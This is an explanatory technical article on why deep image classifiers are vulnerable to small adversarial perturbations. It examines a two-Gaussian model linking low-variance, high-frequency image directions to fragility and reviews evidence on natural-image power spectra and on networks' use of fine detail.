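# High-frequency, low-variance image directions and the adversarial vulnerability of deep networks

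## How does a Gaussian model explain adversarial examples?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "frog" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers. In standard training, an algorithm tunes those numbers on labelled pictures to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network's answers fit the labels. The resulting networks are accurate on new pictures, but someone with access to a network can usually find an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. The altered picture, called an adversarial example, often looks the same as the original to a person.

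One explanation for adversarial examples is based on the statistics of the data. Images vary a lot in some respects and very little in others, and the most accurate way to separate two classes may rely most on the respects that vary least. A change too small to see can then outweigh everything else in the image. This idea can be stated exactly for two classes that each follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Natural images vary least in their fine detail, so the Gaussian model suggests that deep networks are fragile because they rely on that detail.

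### Small changes and how to measure them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error, and found that a barely perceptible change was enough to produce a wrong label. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a one-step method that calculates whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the loss, then changes every pixel by the same tiny amount. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time. The paper attributed the vulnerability to networks behaving too much like linear functions, in which many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output.

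A perturbation usually counts as small if its length is within a budget ε. The l2 length is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. An l∞ budget caps the change to each pixel value separately. *DeepFool* (2015) instead defines a classifier's robustness at a given image as the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the image's predicted label. This is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches labels.

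In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. After standard training, the network classified 95.25% of unmodified test pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 4.49% against an adversary with an l2 budget of 0.25, and to zero with a budget of 0.5. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each number by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 255 steps in which a computer stores brightness.

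The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs perturbed to raise its loss as much as possible within a fixed size limit. With this training, the same kind of network kept 70.9% accuracy against perturbations of size up to 0.5, but its accuracy on unmodified pictures dropped to 90.8%. Such drops remain common. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with standard ones and found only two that beat a standard network of matching design on unmodified pictures. On ImageNet, the best of four robust networks examined in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) labels 79.7% of unmodified pictures correctly, and 62.3% under an attack that can shift each pixel value by up to 4/255.

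### Features that predict the label and break easily

Ilyas and colleagues explain how a model can be accurate but not robust in terms of non-robust features, which are properties of the input that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Formally, a feature is any function f that maps an input x to a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst change to x within the perturbation budget. Standard training optimizes only for usefulness, so it does not favor a visible tail or ear over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

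Their model builds on an earlier one by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In the earlier model, one feature matches the label y 95% of the time, and d other features are each weakly correlated with y. These weak features are Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Averaging them gives over 99% accuracy once η reaches 3/√d. But an adversary who can shift every feature by 2η can make all the weak features correlate with the wrong class, which reduces accuracy to below 1%. More data would not help, because any classifier with 99% standard accuracy in this model has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

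The conflict in that model depends on an l∞ budget, which lets the adversary move all d features as far as it could move one. With η = 3/√d, the attack has an l2 length of 6, which is large compared with the standard deviation of 1 in each faint feature. Ilyas and colleagues instead used unequal variances to explain fragility under small l2 perturbations.

### The two-Gaussian model

An image with d pixel values is a point in a d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a pattern of changes to the pixels. The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each pixel value and the covariance of each pair, which together determine the variance of the data along any direction. The eigenvectors of Σ, called the principal components, are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. If the data are Gaussian, they vary independently along these directions.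 Images in the dataset differ little along a low-variance direction.

In the model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input follows

x ~ N(yμ, Σ).

The two classes form clouds of the same shape, centred at +μ and −μ. The entry of μ along a direction measures the class signal there, which is half the distance between the class means in that direction.

The maximum-likelihood rule assigns x to the class under which x is more probable. For a Gaussian, probability falls with (x − yμ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − yμ), so the rule compares this quantity for y = +1 and y = −1. The terms in x alone and in μ alone cancel, and the difference is 4xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The rule is therefore

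predict sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ),

a linear classifier with weights Σ⁻¹μ. Along a principal component with class signal μᵢ and variance sᵢ, the weight is simply μᵢ/sᵢ. Since the two labels are equally common, this is also the Bayes-optimal classifier, the one with the highest possible accuracy for a known data distribution. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, study the same model and give the accuracy as Φ(√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

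The matrix Σ⁻¹ defines a measure of length called the Mahalanobis length. For a change δ, it is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which measures the change in standard deviations along each principal component. As *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) explains, Euclidean distance suits data that spread equally in all directions, while Mahalanobis distance allows for differences in scale and for correlations. The classifier responds to a change according to its Mahalanobis length, but the adversary is constrained by its l2 length. Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to this mismatch.

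### A worked example

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, have class signal μ = (1, 0.1) and variances 1 and 0.01. Their standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, so the class mean lies one standard deviation from zero in each feature, and the two features are equally informative.

The weights are 1/1 = 1 for x₁ and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for x₂. The second feature has a tenth of the signal but gets ten times the weight, because its variance is 100 times smaller. Accuracy is Φ(√(1 + 1)) = Φ(1.41), about 92%.

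An input at the class mean (1, 0.1) has a score of 1·1 + 10·0.1 = 2. Dividing the score by the length of the weight vector gives the input's distance to the boundary, 2/√101, or about 0.20. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary moves the point to roughly (0.98, −0.10), which barely changes x₁ but shifts x₂ by about two of its standard deviations. Reaching the boundary by changing only x₂ requires a change of 0.2, while changing only x₁ requires a change of 2.

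A classifier that uses x₁ alone has an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84%, and the class mean lies at distance 1 from its boundary. Adding the low-variance feature therefore raises accuracy by eight percentage points but reduces this distance by four fifths. Under an l2 budget of 0.2, the optimal rule's accuracy drops to about 50%, below the one-feature rule's 79%. With a budget of 0.5, the accuracies are about 2% for the optimal rule and 69% for the one-feature rule.

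*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a formula that shows why x₂ is the weak point. For a linear feature with weight vector a, an l2 adversary with budget ε lowers the correlation with the label by ε‖a‖/‖a‖_Σ, where ‖a‖ is the length of a and ‖a‖_Σ is the spread of the data along it (here with both classes pooled). Both features start with a correlation of 0.71, and the adversary lowers it by 0.71ε for x₁ and 7.1ε for x₂. As a result, x₂ stops predicting the label at ε = 0.1 and predicts the wrong one beyond that, while x₁ remains predictive until ε = 1.

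The Gaussian explanation depends on the variances being unequal across directions. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves that for two Gaussians with identity covariance, the maximum-likelihood classifier is also the most robust one, for any l2 budget below half the distance between the means. When the variance is the same in every direction, the classifier's weights point from one class mean to the other, which is the best direction for both accuracy and robustness.

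Dan and colleagues write the weights of the best classifier under attack as Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z is the vector within the attack budget that minimizes the Mahalanobis length of μ − z. For an l2 budget smaller than the length of μ, the weights are proportional to μᵢ/(sᵢ + t), where the constant t grows with the budget. The adversary therefore has the same effect on the weights as adding variance t in every direction. When the variances differ, this shrinks the weights on low-variance directions much more than those on high-variance ones. In the example, a budget of 0.2 gives t ≈ 0.21, and the weight on x₂ falls from ten times that on x₁ to about half of it. The new rule has 85% accuracy without an adversary and just under 80% with one.

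Theorists still use this set-up. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) tests its theory on a Gaussian model built so that the most accurate and the most robust directions differ. The model's ten informative coordinates range from one with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01, the same as x₂, to one with mean 1 and variance 10. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) analyzes Gaussian inputs with any covariance, including variances that fall off as a power law.

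### Theorem 1, one direction at a time

Ilyas and colleagues state the link between variance and vulnerability as a theorem about the loss. The loss here is the negative log-likelihood of x under its own class, which, up to constants, is the squared Mahalanobis distance from x to its class mean. Instead of a hard budget, the adversary pays a price C for the size of the perturbation. For a classifier that has learned the true μ and Σ, the theorem gives the average rise in loss as

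tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d,

where I is the identity matrix and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. If the total variance is fixed, the rise is smallest when all directions have the same variance.

The formula is easier to read one principal component at a time. Let s be the variance along the component and v the distance of x from its class mean along it. (The theorem as printed charges for the length of the perturbation, but the proof charges for its square and drops constant factors; the same convention applies here.) By adding δ, the adversary raises the loss to (v + δ)²/s and pays Cδ². The best choice is δ = v/(Cs − 1), which stretches the deviation from v to v·Cs/(Cs − 1). Since v²/s averages 1, this component adds

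(Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1

to the loss, and the trace is the sum of these terms over all components. The price C has to exceed 1/s for the smallest s, or the adversary would gain without limit.

Where Cs is large, the term is close to 2/(Cs), so halving the variance roughly doubles the damage. As Cs falls towards 1, the term grows without bound. In the example, with C = 200, the component with variance 1 contributes 0.01 and the component with variance 0.01 contributes 3. Splitting the same total variance equally between the two would reduce the sum from 3.01 to 0.04. In a space of thousands of dimensions with very unequal variances, the few components with the smallest variances can account for nearly all of the sum.

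The formula does not contain μ. It measures how improbable the adversary can make x under its own class, and the adversary does this best by pushing x further from its class mean, on whichever side x already lies. In a given direction, this moves about half of all inputs away from the other class, so the loss can rise without causing any wrong labels.

Whether the model mislabels an input depends on the class signal. In the table, only the signal in x₂ changes. The variances stay at 1 and 0.01, and the signal in x₁ stays at 1.

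| Class signal in x₂ | Weights on (x₁, x₂) | Accuracy | Distance from class mean to boundary | Rise in loss by Theorem 1 (C = 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 1.00 | 3.01 |
| 0.01 | (1, 1) | 84.3% | 0.71 | 3.01 |
| 0.03 | (1, 3) | 85.2% | 0.34 | 3.01 |
| 0.1 | (1, 10) | 92.1% | 0.20 | 3.01 |

When x₂ carries no signal, the classifier ignores it and its low variance does no harm, although the vulnerability given by Theorem 1 is the same as before. But with a signal of only 0.03, the optimal rule uses x₂, which raises accuracy by one percentage point and reduces the distance to the boundary by two thirds. Training that optimizes only accuracy will always favor this rule.

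Dan and colleagues give a starker example, with an l∞ budget, in which covariance alone does not determine how robust a classifier can be. Two models have the same identity covariance and the same accuracy without an adversary. In the first, all the signal is in a single coordinate, and a nearly perfect robust classifier exists when d is large. In the second, the signal is spread evenly over all d coordinates, and no classifier does better than chance under the same budget.

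### What would have to be true of images

For the Gaussian account to explain adversarial examples in deep image classifiers, four claims must hold.

1. Variance falls with frequency. Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats across the image, and high frequencies are fine detail. The low-variance directions of natural images have to be their high frequencies, which is a question about their power spectrum, the average squared amplitude of images at each spatial frequency.

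2. High frequencies carry class signal. Since the weight on a direction is μᵢ/sᵢ, the signal may shrink towards high frequencies, but it has to shrink more slowly than the variance. Goh's plot of trucks against frogs in CIFAR-10 is a warning: taken one at a time, the high-frequency components were less robust and also less useful, and he obtained a useful non-robust feature only by combining components. That is no refutation, because a component can be less useful than another and still get a larger weight, if its variance is small enough.

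3. Networks place their boundary closest along low-variance directions. The Gaussian rule does this because it is optimal for its data. A deep network is whatever its architecture and training produce, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, expressly do not claim that every model will pick up the non-robust features its data contain. The mismatch can go the other way too: *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports standard training producing fragile networks even on data whose optimal classifier is robust.

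4. Adversarial training reduces reliance on those directions first. In the model this follows from the constant t, and Ilyas and colleagues derive a similar effect for the covariance that a robust learner estimates. In a deep network, adversarial training should therefore cut sensitivity to high frequencies well before it touches the coarse structure of the image.

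## Are the low-variance directions of natural images their high frequencies?

Principal components approximately match spatial frequencies when the statistics of the images are the same everywhere in the frame. This is nearly true of large collections of photographs, and their variance falls steeply with frequency, so their low-variance directions are approximately their high frequencies. Other datasets may not show this match, because principal components depend on the dataset, while spatial frequencies depend only on image size. Whether an accurate classifier puts its largest weights on fine detail also depends on how quickly the class signal falls with frequency.

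### Writing an image as a sum of waves

In a greyscale image of N by N pixels, a Fourier wave is a pattern of light and dark stripes that completes a whole number of cycles, u, across the image and a whole number, v, down it. Its frequency is f = √(u² + v²), in cycles per image. At f = 0 the pattern is uniform brightness. The finest stripes along either axis alternate from one pixel to the next, completing N/2 cycles. Most frequencies come in a sine and a cosine version, which differ only in where the stripes fall.

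Scaled to length one, N² of these waves form an orthonormal basis, meaning that they are perpendicular to one another and every image is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the image's Fourier coefficients. The squared coefficients add up to the same total as the squared pixel values, so a perturbation has the same l2 length whether it is computed from pixels or from coefficients. An adversary with an l2 budget can therefore change a single coefficient by the same amount at any frequency.

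The Fourier basis treats an image as if its right edge were joined to its left and its bottom to its top. If the sky is brighter than the ground, this creates a sharp jump at the seam, which shows up as fine detail that the picture does not contain. The discrete cosine basis avoids this jump by reflecting the image at its edges. It uses only cosine waves, which can complete half cycles as well as whole ones. In both bases, the waves range from coarse to fine.

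### Why the principal components are waves

Suppose the covariance between two pixels depends only on the displacement between them, and not on where in the image they are. Statisticians call such data stationary. For a single row of pixels, write c(d) for the covariance of two pixels that are d apart. Multiplying a pattern by the covariance matrix replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of all the pixels around it, and the weights c(d) are the same at every position. For a cosine wave with angular frequency ω, the result at pixel n is

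Σ_d c(d) cos(ω(n − d)) = cos(ωn) · Σ_d c(d) cos(ωd).

The sine terms cancel because c(d) = c(−d). The output is the original wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix and the constant is its eigenvalue. In other words, the waves are principal components, and the power spectrum is the list of their variances. (Strictly, power equals variance only for coefficients with mean zero. Under stationarity every pixel has the same mean, so this holds at all frequencies except f = 0.)

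Suppose four pixels in a ring each have variance 1, with covariance 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between opposite pixels. Uniform brightness then has variance 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.25, the two one-cycle waves have 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 each, and the alternating pattern has 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25. These add up to 4, the total variance of the pixels. The alternating pattern is the finest of the four, and it has the least variance because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

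Photographs do not wrap around, so the sum loses some of its terms near the edges. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) cautions that the link between principal components and waves is rigorous only in the limit of very large images, and that it is hard to establish in theory how good the approximation is at ordinary sizes.

In practice, different Fourier waves are nearly uncorrelated in natural images. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, measured the covariance of greyscale images from STL-10, a varied set of 96 by 96 pixel photographs. The mean and standard deviation were almost the same at every pixel, apart from a slight brightening towards the top. The covariance between different waves was close to zero, with exceptions mostly along the horizontal and vertical axes. Randono attributes these more to the seam where the Fourier transform joins opposite edges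 of the image than to horizons, tree trunks and cropping. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10, where the covariance matrix of 32 randomly chosen squared coefficients was close to diagonal.

Principal component analysis also links low variance to high frequency. According to *Spectral Networks and Locally Connected Networks on Graphs* (2013), the principal components of images of a fixed size correspond to the discrete cosine basis, ordered by frequency. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) identified the strongest Fourier wave in each principal component and found that components with smaller eigenvalues matched higher frequencies.

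### The 1/f² law

Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, photographed six scenes in England and Greece that contained no buildings or other artificial objects. In all six, amplitude fell with frequency f roughly as 1/f, so power fell roughly as 1/f². Field also gave a reason to expect this. Doubling the distance to a scene doubles the frequency of all its detail, shifting it up one octave. If images have the same statistics at every viewing distance, each octave must contain the same total power. The number of waves per octave grows as f², so the power of each wave must fall as 1/f².

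The law describes an average, and Field named a field of grass and the night sky as scenes that would not follow it. *The statistics of natural images* (Ruderman, 1994) fits the spectrum as 1/f^(2−η), where η is a small correction. For 70 photographs of woods in New Jersey, η was 0.19, giving an exponent of 1.81. For beaches, it was about −0.3, giving an exponent of about 2.3. The paper traces the first report of power-law scaling to a 1957 study of television signals.

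Image-classification datasets look broadly similar. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, averaged the Fourier amplitudes of the CIFAR-10 validation images and found them concentrated at low frequencies. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, plot the CIFAR-10 power spectrum against a 1/f² line, their reference for natural images. Randono's STL-10 pictures have a steeper spectrum, close to 1/f³. That fit weights every wave equally and most waves are high-frequency, so it mainly describes fine detail, which resizing and compression tend to weaken.

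A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide, so its frequencies reach 16 cycles along each axis. Under the 1/f² law, variance falls by a factor of 16² = 256 between 1 and 16 cycles. ImageNet classifiers typically take pictures 224 pixels wide, which reach 112 cycles, and there the factor is about 12,500. The exponent matters a good deal over such a range:

| Variance falls as | Measured on | Drop from 1 to 16 cycles | Drop from 1 to 112 cycles |
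|---|---|---|---|
| f^−1.81 | woods (Ruderman) | 150 | 5,100 |
| f^−2 | rough average (Field) | 256 | 12,500 |
| f^−2.3 | beaches (Ruderman) | 590 | 52,000 |
| f^−3 | STL-10 (Randono) | 4,096 | 1.4 million |

For 32 by 32 greyscale pictures whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2 around each picture's average brightness, the 1/f² law gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 along a wave with one cycle and 0.09 along a wave with 16 cycles. A perturbation of l2 length 0.5, the budget that reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network to zero accuracy, is about a third of a standard deviation along the one-cycle wave and nearly six standard deviations along the 16-cycle wave.

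### Low variance without high frequency

In colour images, variance depends on colour as well as frequency, so some low-variance directions are coarse patterns of colour. Every frequency has three directions, one for overall brightness and two for differences between the red, green and blue channels. Ruderman cites measurements by Burton and Moorhead in which natural scenes produced highly correlated responses in the eye's three types of colour receptor, with a spectrum near 1/f² in each. If the three channels have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the brightness direction has 2.8 times the variance of a single channel, and each colour-difference direction has 0.1 times. With this 28-fold gap and a 1/f² spectrum, a shift between reddish and greenish at one cycle across the picture has as little variance as a grey pattern at about five cycles.

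Colour also helps to explain why real eigenvalues spread further than the 1/f² law suggests. In the corners of the frequency grid, where stripes are finest in both directions, CIFAR-10 reaches 22.6 cycles, and the law predicts 512 times less variance than at one cycle. Multiplying by the factor of 28 from colour gives about 14,000. Ramesh and colleagues report eigenvalues spanning more than a factor of a million for many of their datasets, so something else must also contribute, and compression is a plausible candidate.

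Principal components differ more from Fourier waves in datasets where objects have a fixed position. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, faces appear in roughly the same place. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) computes the correlations between Fourier coefficients for these portraits and finds a few eigenvalues well separated from the rest. Some groups of waves vary together, so the principal components mix frequencies.

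MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a blank background, is the clearest counterexample. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) used the last principal component as a direction along which images of 3s and 7s hardly vary. They expected it to lie among the outer pixels, which are blank in every image. Changing one of these pixels adds equal power at every frequency, so a direction with almost no variance need not be high-frequency. In their experiment on photographs of house numbers, however, perturbations along low-variance components did look like fine detail.

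### What the Gaussian classifier does with a 1/f² spectrum

Let the variance along a wave of frequency f be f^−2, and let the class signal be f^−a, where a larger a means that the signal fades faster. The Gaussian classifier's weight is the signal divided by the variance:

weight = f^−a / f^−2 = f^(2−a).

The usefulness of a single direction depends on its squared signal-to-noise ratio:

(f^−a)² / f^−2 = f^(2−2a).

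The table gives each quantity at 16 cycles relative to its value at one cycle.

| a | Class signal | Weight | Squared signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 16 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1/64 | 4 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 1/256 | 1 | 1/256 |
| 3 | 1/4,096 | 1/16 | 1/65,536 |

With a = 1, the signal shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation, so fine and coarse waves are equally informative, but the finest get 16 times the weight. With a = 2, the signal shrinks in proportion to the variance, and every wave gets the same weight. With a = 3, coarse waves get the larger weights. The spectrum is equally steep in all three cases, so a steep spectrum alone does not make the classifier depend on high frequencies. Goh's result for trucks and frogs is consistent with any a above 1, and for a between 1 and 2 the high-frequency components still get larger weights despite being less useful.

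All this depends on how a compares with the exponent of the spectrum. If variance falls as f^−3, as in Randono's data, the weights become f^(3−a), and a = 2 gives the finest waves 16 times the weight of the coarsest.

There are also many more fine waves than coarse ones, with the number per octave growing as f². The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary runs along the weight vector, so each wave's share of the perturbation's squared length is proportional to its squared weight, f^(4−2a), and an octave's share grows as f^(6−2a). At a = 2 all waves have equal shares, so the perturbation would look like white noise. Each octave then has four times the share of the one below, and about three quarters of the perturbation lies between 8 and 16 cycles. The perturbation is spread evenly over the octaves at a = 3 and is mostly coarse only when a is larger than that.

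The exponent a cannot be much lower than 1. Measured spectra pool all the classes, so the variance at each frequency includes the squared class signal as well as the variation within each class. If the pooled variance falls as f^−2 and the signal falls more slowly than f^−1, the squared signal would exceed the pooled variance at high enough frequencies, which is impossible. The Gaussian account is therefore on its strongest ground at a = 1, where class differences make up the same fraction of the variance at every frequency.

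### The class signal in real images

Waves are the principal components if image statistics do not depend on position. If this also holds within each class, then the average truck picture is a uniform patch, and so is the average frog picture. The class means can still differ in overall brightness or colour, but the class signal is zero at every frequency above f = 0. Any signal at higher frequencies has to come from objects having a usual place in the frame. Randono's average image is nearly uniform, which suggests that such effects are small, although it pools many kinds of subject.

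Classes can also differ in their covariance, which the two-Gaussian model rules out. Trucks may have more fine detail than frogs, wherever it falls in the picture. Suppose the class means are equal, but along each wave the variance is s in one class and (1 + δ)s in the other. The best classifier multiplies each squared coefficient by δ/(2(1 + δ)s), adds up the results, and compares the total with a threshold. Typical coefficients have size √s, so for small δ the total's sensitivity to a small change in one coefficient is proportional to δ/√s. Under the 1/f² law, this is proportional to δ·f. If the relative difference δ is the same at all frequencies, sensitivity grows with frequency as in the two-Gaussian model with a = 1. The Gaussian mechanism can therefore work without any difference in means, although the classifier is no longer linear.

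A bigger departure is that images are not Gaussian. In *Statistics of Natural Images*, Ruderman and Bialek found that extreme values of contrast in photographs of woods were far more common than a Gaussian predicts, even after averaging over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. Almost any small linear filter gave the same result. Torralba and Weiss nevertheless found that most individual Fourier coefficients in CIFAR-10 have a nearly Gaussian distribution. Both findings can hold because each Fourier coefficient adds up contributions from the whole image, while the structure of edges and objects lies in how the coefficients line up with one another. A Gaussian with the right power spectrum lacks this alignment, so it produces pictures that look like clouds.

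For any two classes with the same covariance, Gaussian or not, the weights Σ⁻¹μ give the linear score that best separates the class means relative to the spread within each class. But a deep network can also use the alignment of the waves, which the power spectrum does not capture.

Ramesh and colleagues found two pieces of evidence that the fine detail is not just camera noise, which would carry no class signal. In M3ED, a dataset of outdoor scenes recorded for robotics, the estimated noise was well below even the smallest eigenvalue. When they drew repeated random samples from CIFAR-10 and recomputed the principal components for each, the low-variance components spanned similar directions across samples, though less reliably than the high-variance ones.

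No published estimate of a appears to exist for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The closest measurement is by Ramesh and colleagues, who divided the principal components of CIFAR-10 into groups of ten and measured each group's mutual information with the label, which is how much knowing those components reduces uncertainty about the label. The highest-variance group had the most information, but groups with much lower variance still had much more than a control with shuffled labels.

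In the two-Gaussian model, the mutual information along a weakly informative direction is about half its squared signal-to-noise ratio, so it should scale with frequency as f^(2−2a). This declines for any a above 1, so observing a decline does not distinguish a = 1.5, where the weights favor fine detail, from a = 3, where they favor coarse structure. Mutual information also depends on differences in variance between classes, which are not part of μ. Networks trained on filtered images can classify pictures from fine detail alone, so the label information there is usable, but their accuracy does not determine a either.

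## Do high frequencies help to predict the label, and do networks use them?

High frequencies can carry information about the label that a network doesn't use, so the two questions need different experiments. To test whether the information is present, researchers filter the images, train a new network on what is left, and test it on images filtered in the same way. To test whether an ordinary network uses it, they train the network on unfiltered images and filter only the test images. High frequencies clearly help to predict the label, but how much networks rely on them varies considerably with the dataset and the network.

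### Accuracy from fine detail alone

Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures after removing nearly all the low frequencies. What remained was almost invisible to people until the pictures were normalised. The networks still classified about 50% of the pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When the researchers instead kept only low frequencies, which left blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%.

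The two percentages depend on where each filter cuts, so they do not show which end of the spectrum is more informative. In general, accuracy fell much faster when Yin and colleagues removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones. They trained one network on pictures containing only waves with at most 22 cycles along either axis, which make up 4% of the waves in a 224-pixel picture. It reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for a network trained on unfiltered pictures.

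Fine and coarse detail carry much of the same information about the label, and frequencies above 22 cycles add only about five percentage points of accuracy. That may still be enough for the Gaussian mechanism, because in the two-feature example, a low-variance feature that added one point of accuracy cut the distance to the boundary by two thirds.

### Splitting pictures into a low and a high part

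Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on whole CIFAR-10 pictures. They then split pictures into low- and high-frequency parts. They took the Fourier transform of each colour channel, put the coefficients within a radius r of zero frequency into the low part and the rest into the high part, and turned each part back into a picture.

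At r = 12, the low part looks almost the same to a person as the original, and the high part is barely visible. Yet for eight test pictures, including a frog, a truck and a cat, the network labelled the original and the high part correctly but the low part wrongly. When the researchers split pictures with a standard denoising method instead, they found far fewer such cases, which suggests the network was responding to more than random noise.

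In a later article with the same title, Wang (2020) put the number of these pictures at about 600, compared with 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set. Wang argues that training gives networks no reason to learn only low frequencies, so they may learn a mixture, but does not claim that they prefer high frequencies. A mixture is not enough for the Gaussian account, which requires larger weights on fine detail than on coarse structure.

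Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them. Their detector scored 35.6% on the standard precision measure with whole pictures. With r = 128, it scored 27.5% on the low-frequency parts and 10.7% on the high-frequency parts. But in 1,684 of the 5,000 pictures, it detected some objects better in the low-frequency part than in the original, for no reason that a person could see.

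### Coarse structure first, fine detail later

Wang and colleagues tested a network on the low-frequency parts of its training pictures as training went on, to see when it learned each part. After one pass through the data, it correctly classified about 40% of the pictures at r = 4, which keep only the coarsest structure. They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorize. That network needed 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a comparable training accuracy, and it learned almost nothing that worked on the r = 4 pictures. They concluded that a network trained on real labels learns coarse structure first and fine detail gradually, while one trained on shuffled labels treats both alike.

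They suggest that networks learn coarse structure first because it predicts the label more reliably, so learning it reduces the loss fastest. A linear classifier trained on the Gaussian model learns in a similar order. If its weights start at zero, they first change in proportion to the class signal μᵢ and reach the optimal μᵢ/sᵢ only after longer training. If the signal shrinks as frequency rises, coarse waves get larger weights than fine ones early in training, even where their optimal weights are smaller.

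As a check, Wang and colleagues trained networks on only the low or only the high parts and tested them on whole pictures:

| Radius r | Trained on low parts | Trained on high parts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Guessing would give 10%, so most of the networks trained on high parts learned nothing that they could apply to whole pictures. The high parts could still contain information. All of these networks classified at least 93% of their own training pictures correctly, but those pictures were faint outlines, without the strong coarse structure of whole pictures. Yin and colleagues removed the coarse structure from the test pictures too, and got 50% accuracy on a much harder task.

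Tests on high-pass images have the same problem. These images are unlike anything in an ordinary network's training data, so a wrong answer may mean that the network does not use fine detail, or only that the input is too unfamiliar. A right answer is better evidence, but it does not show how much the fine detail matters when the rest of the image is present.

Training methods also affect how well networks use high frequencies. Wang and colleagues found that networks with batch normalization, a common technique that rescales signals inside the network, did much better on the high-frequency parts of images. They suggest that rescaling makes fine detail, which has a small amplitude, easier to learn.

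### Does using fine detail trade robustness for accuracy?

Wang and colleagues argue that using high frequencies can make a network vulnerable to attack. They assume that people label a picture by its low-frequency part alone, and that removing the high-frequency part changes the network's answer for at least one picture. If the network labels that whole picture as a person would, it must mislabel the low-frequency part, because a person would give both the same label. An adversary can then cause an error by removing the high-frequency part, so the network cannot be both accurate and robust on this picture if the perturbation budget is large enough to allow that removal.

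The logic is sound, but this distance is much larger than the usual budgets. Under the 1/f² law, waves above 12 cycles hold about 12% of the variance of a 32 by 32 greyscale picture. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, as before, erasing these waves changes the picture by an l2 distance of 2.2. If variance falls as f^−3, the distance is still about 0.9. A budget of 0.5 was enough to reduce a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero, so most successful attacks must work by some smaller change than deleting the fine detail.

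The argument would also work for any other part of a picture that people ignore, whatever its variance. It lacks the Gaussian model's link between low variance and large weights.

### Networks that neglect useful detail

Networks trained in the standard way do not always use fine detail that would help them predict the label. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images in which texture matters more than shape, such as tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. When they removed the lowest frequencies from the training and test images, accuracy rose by as much as 10%.

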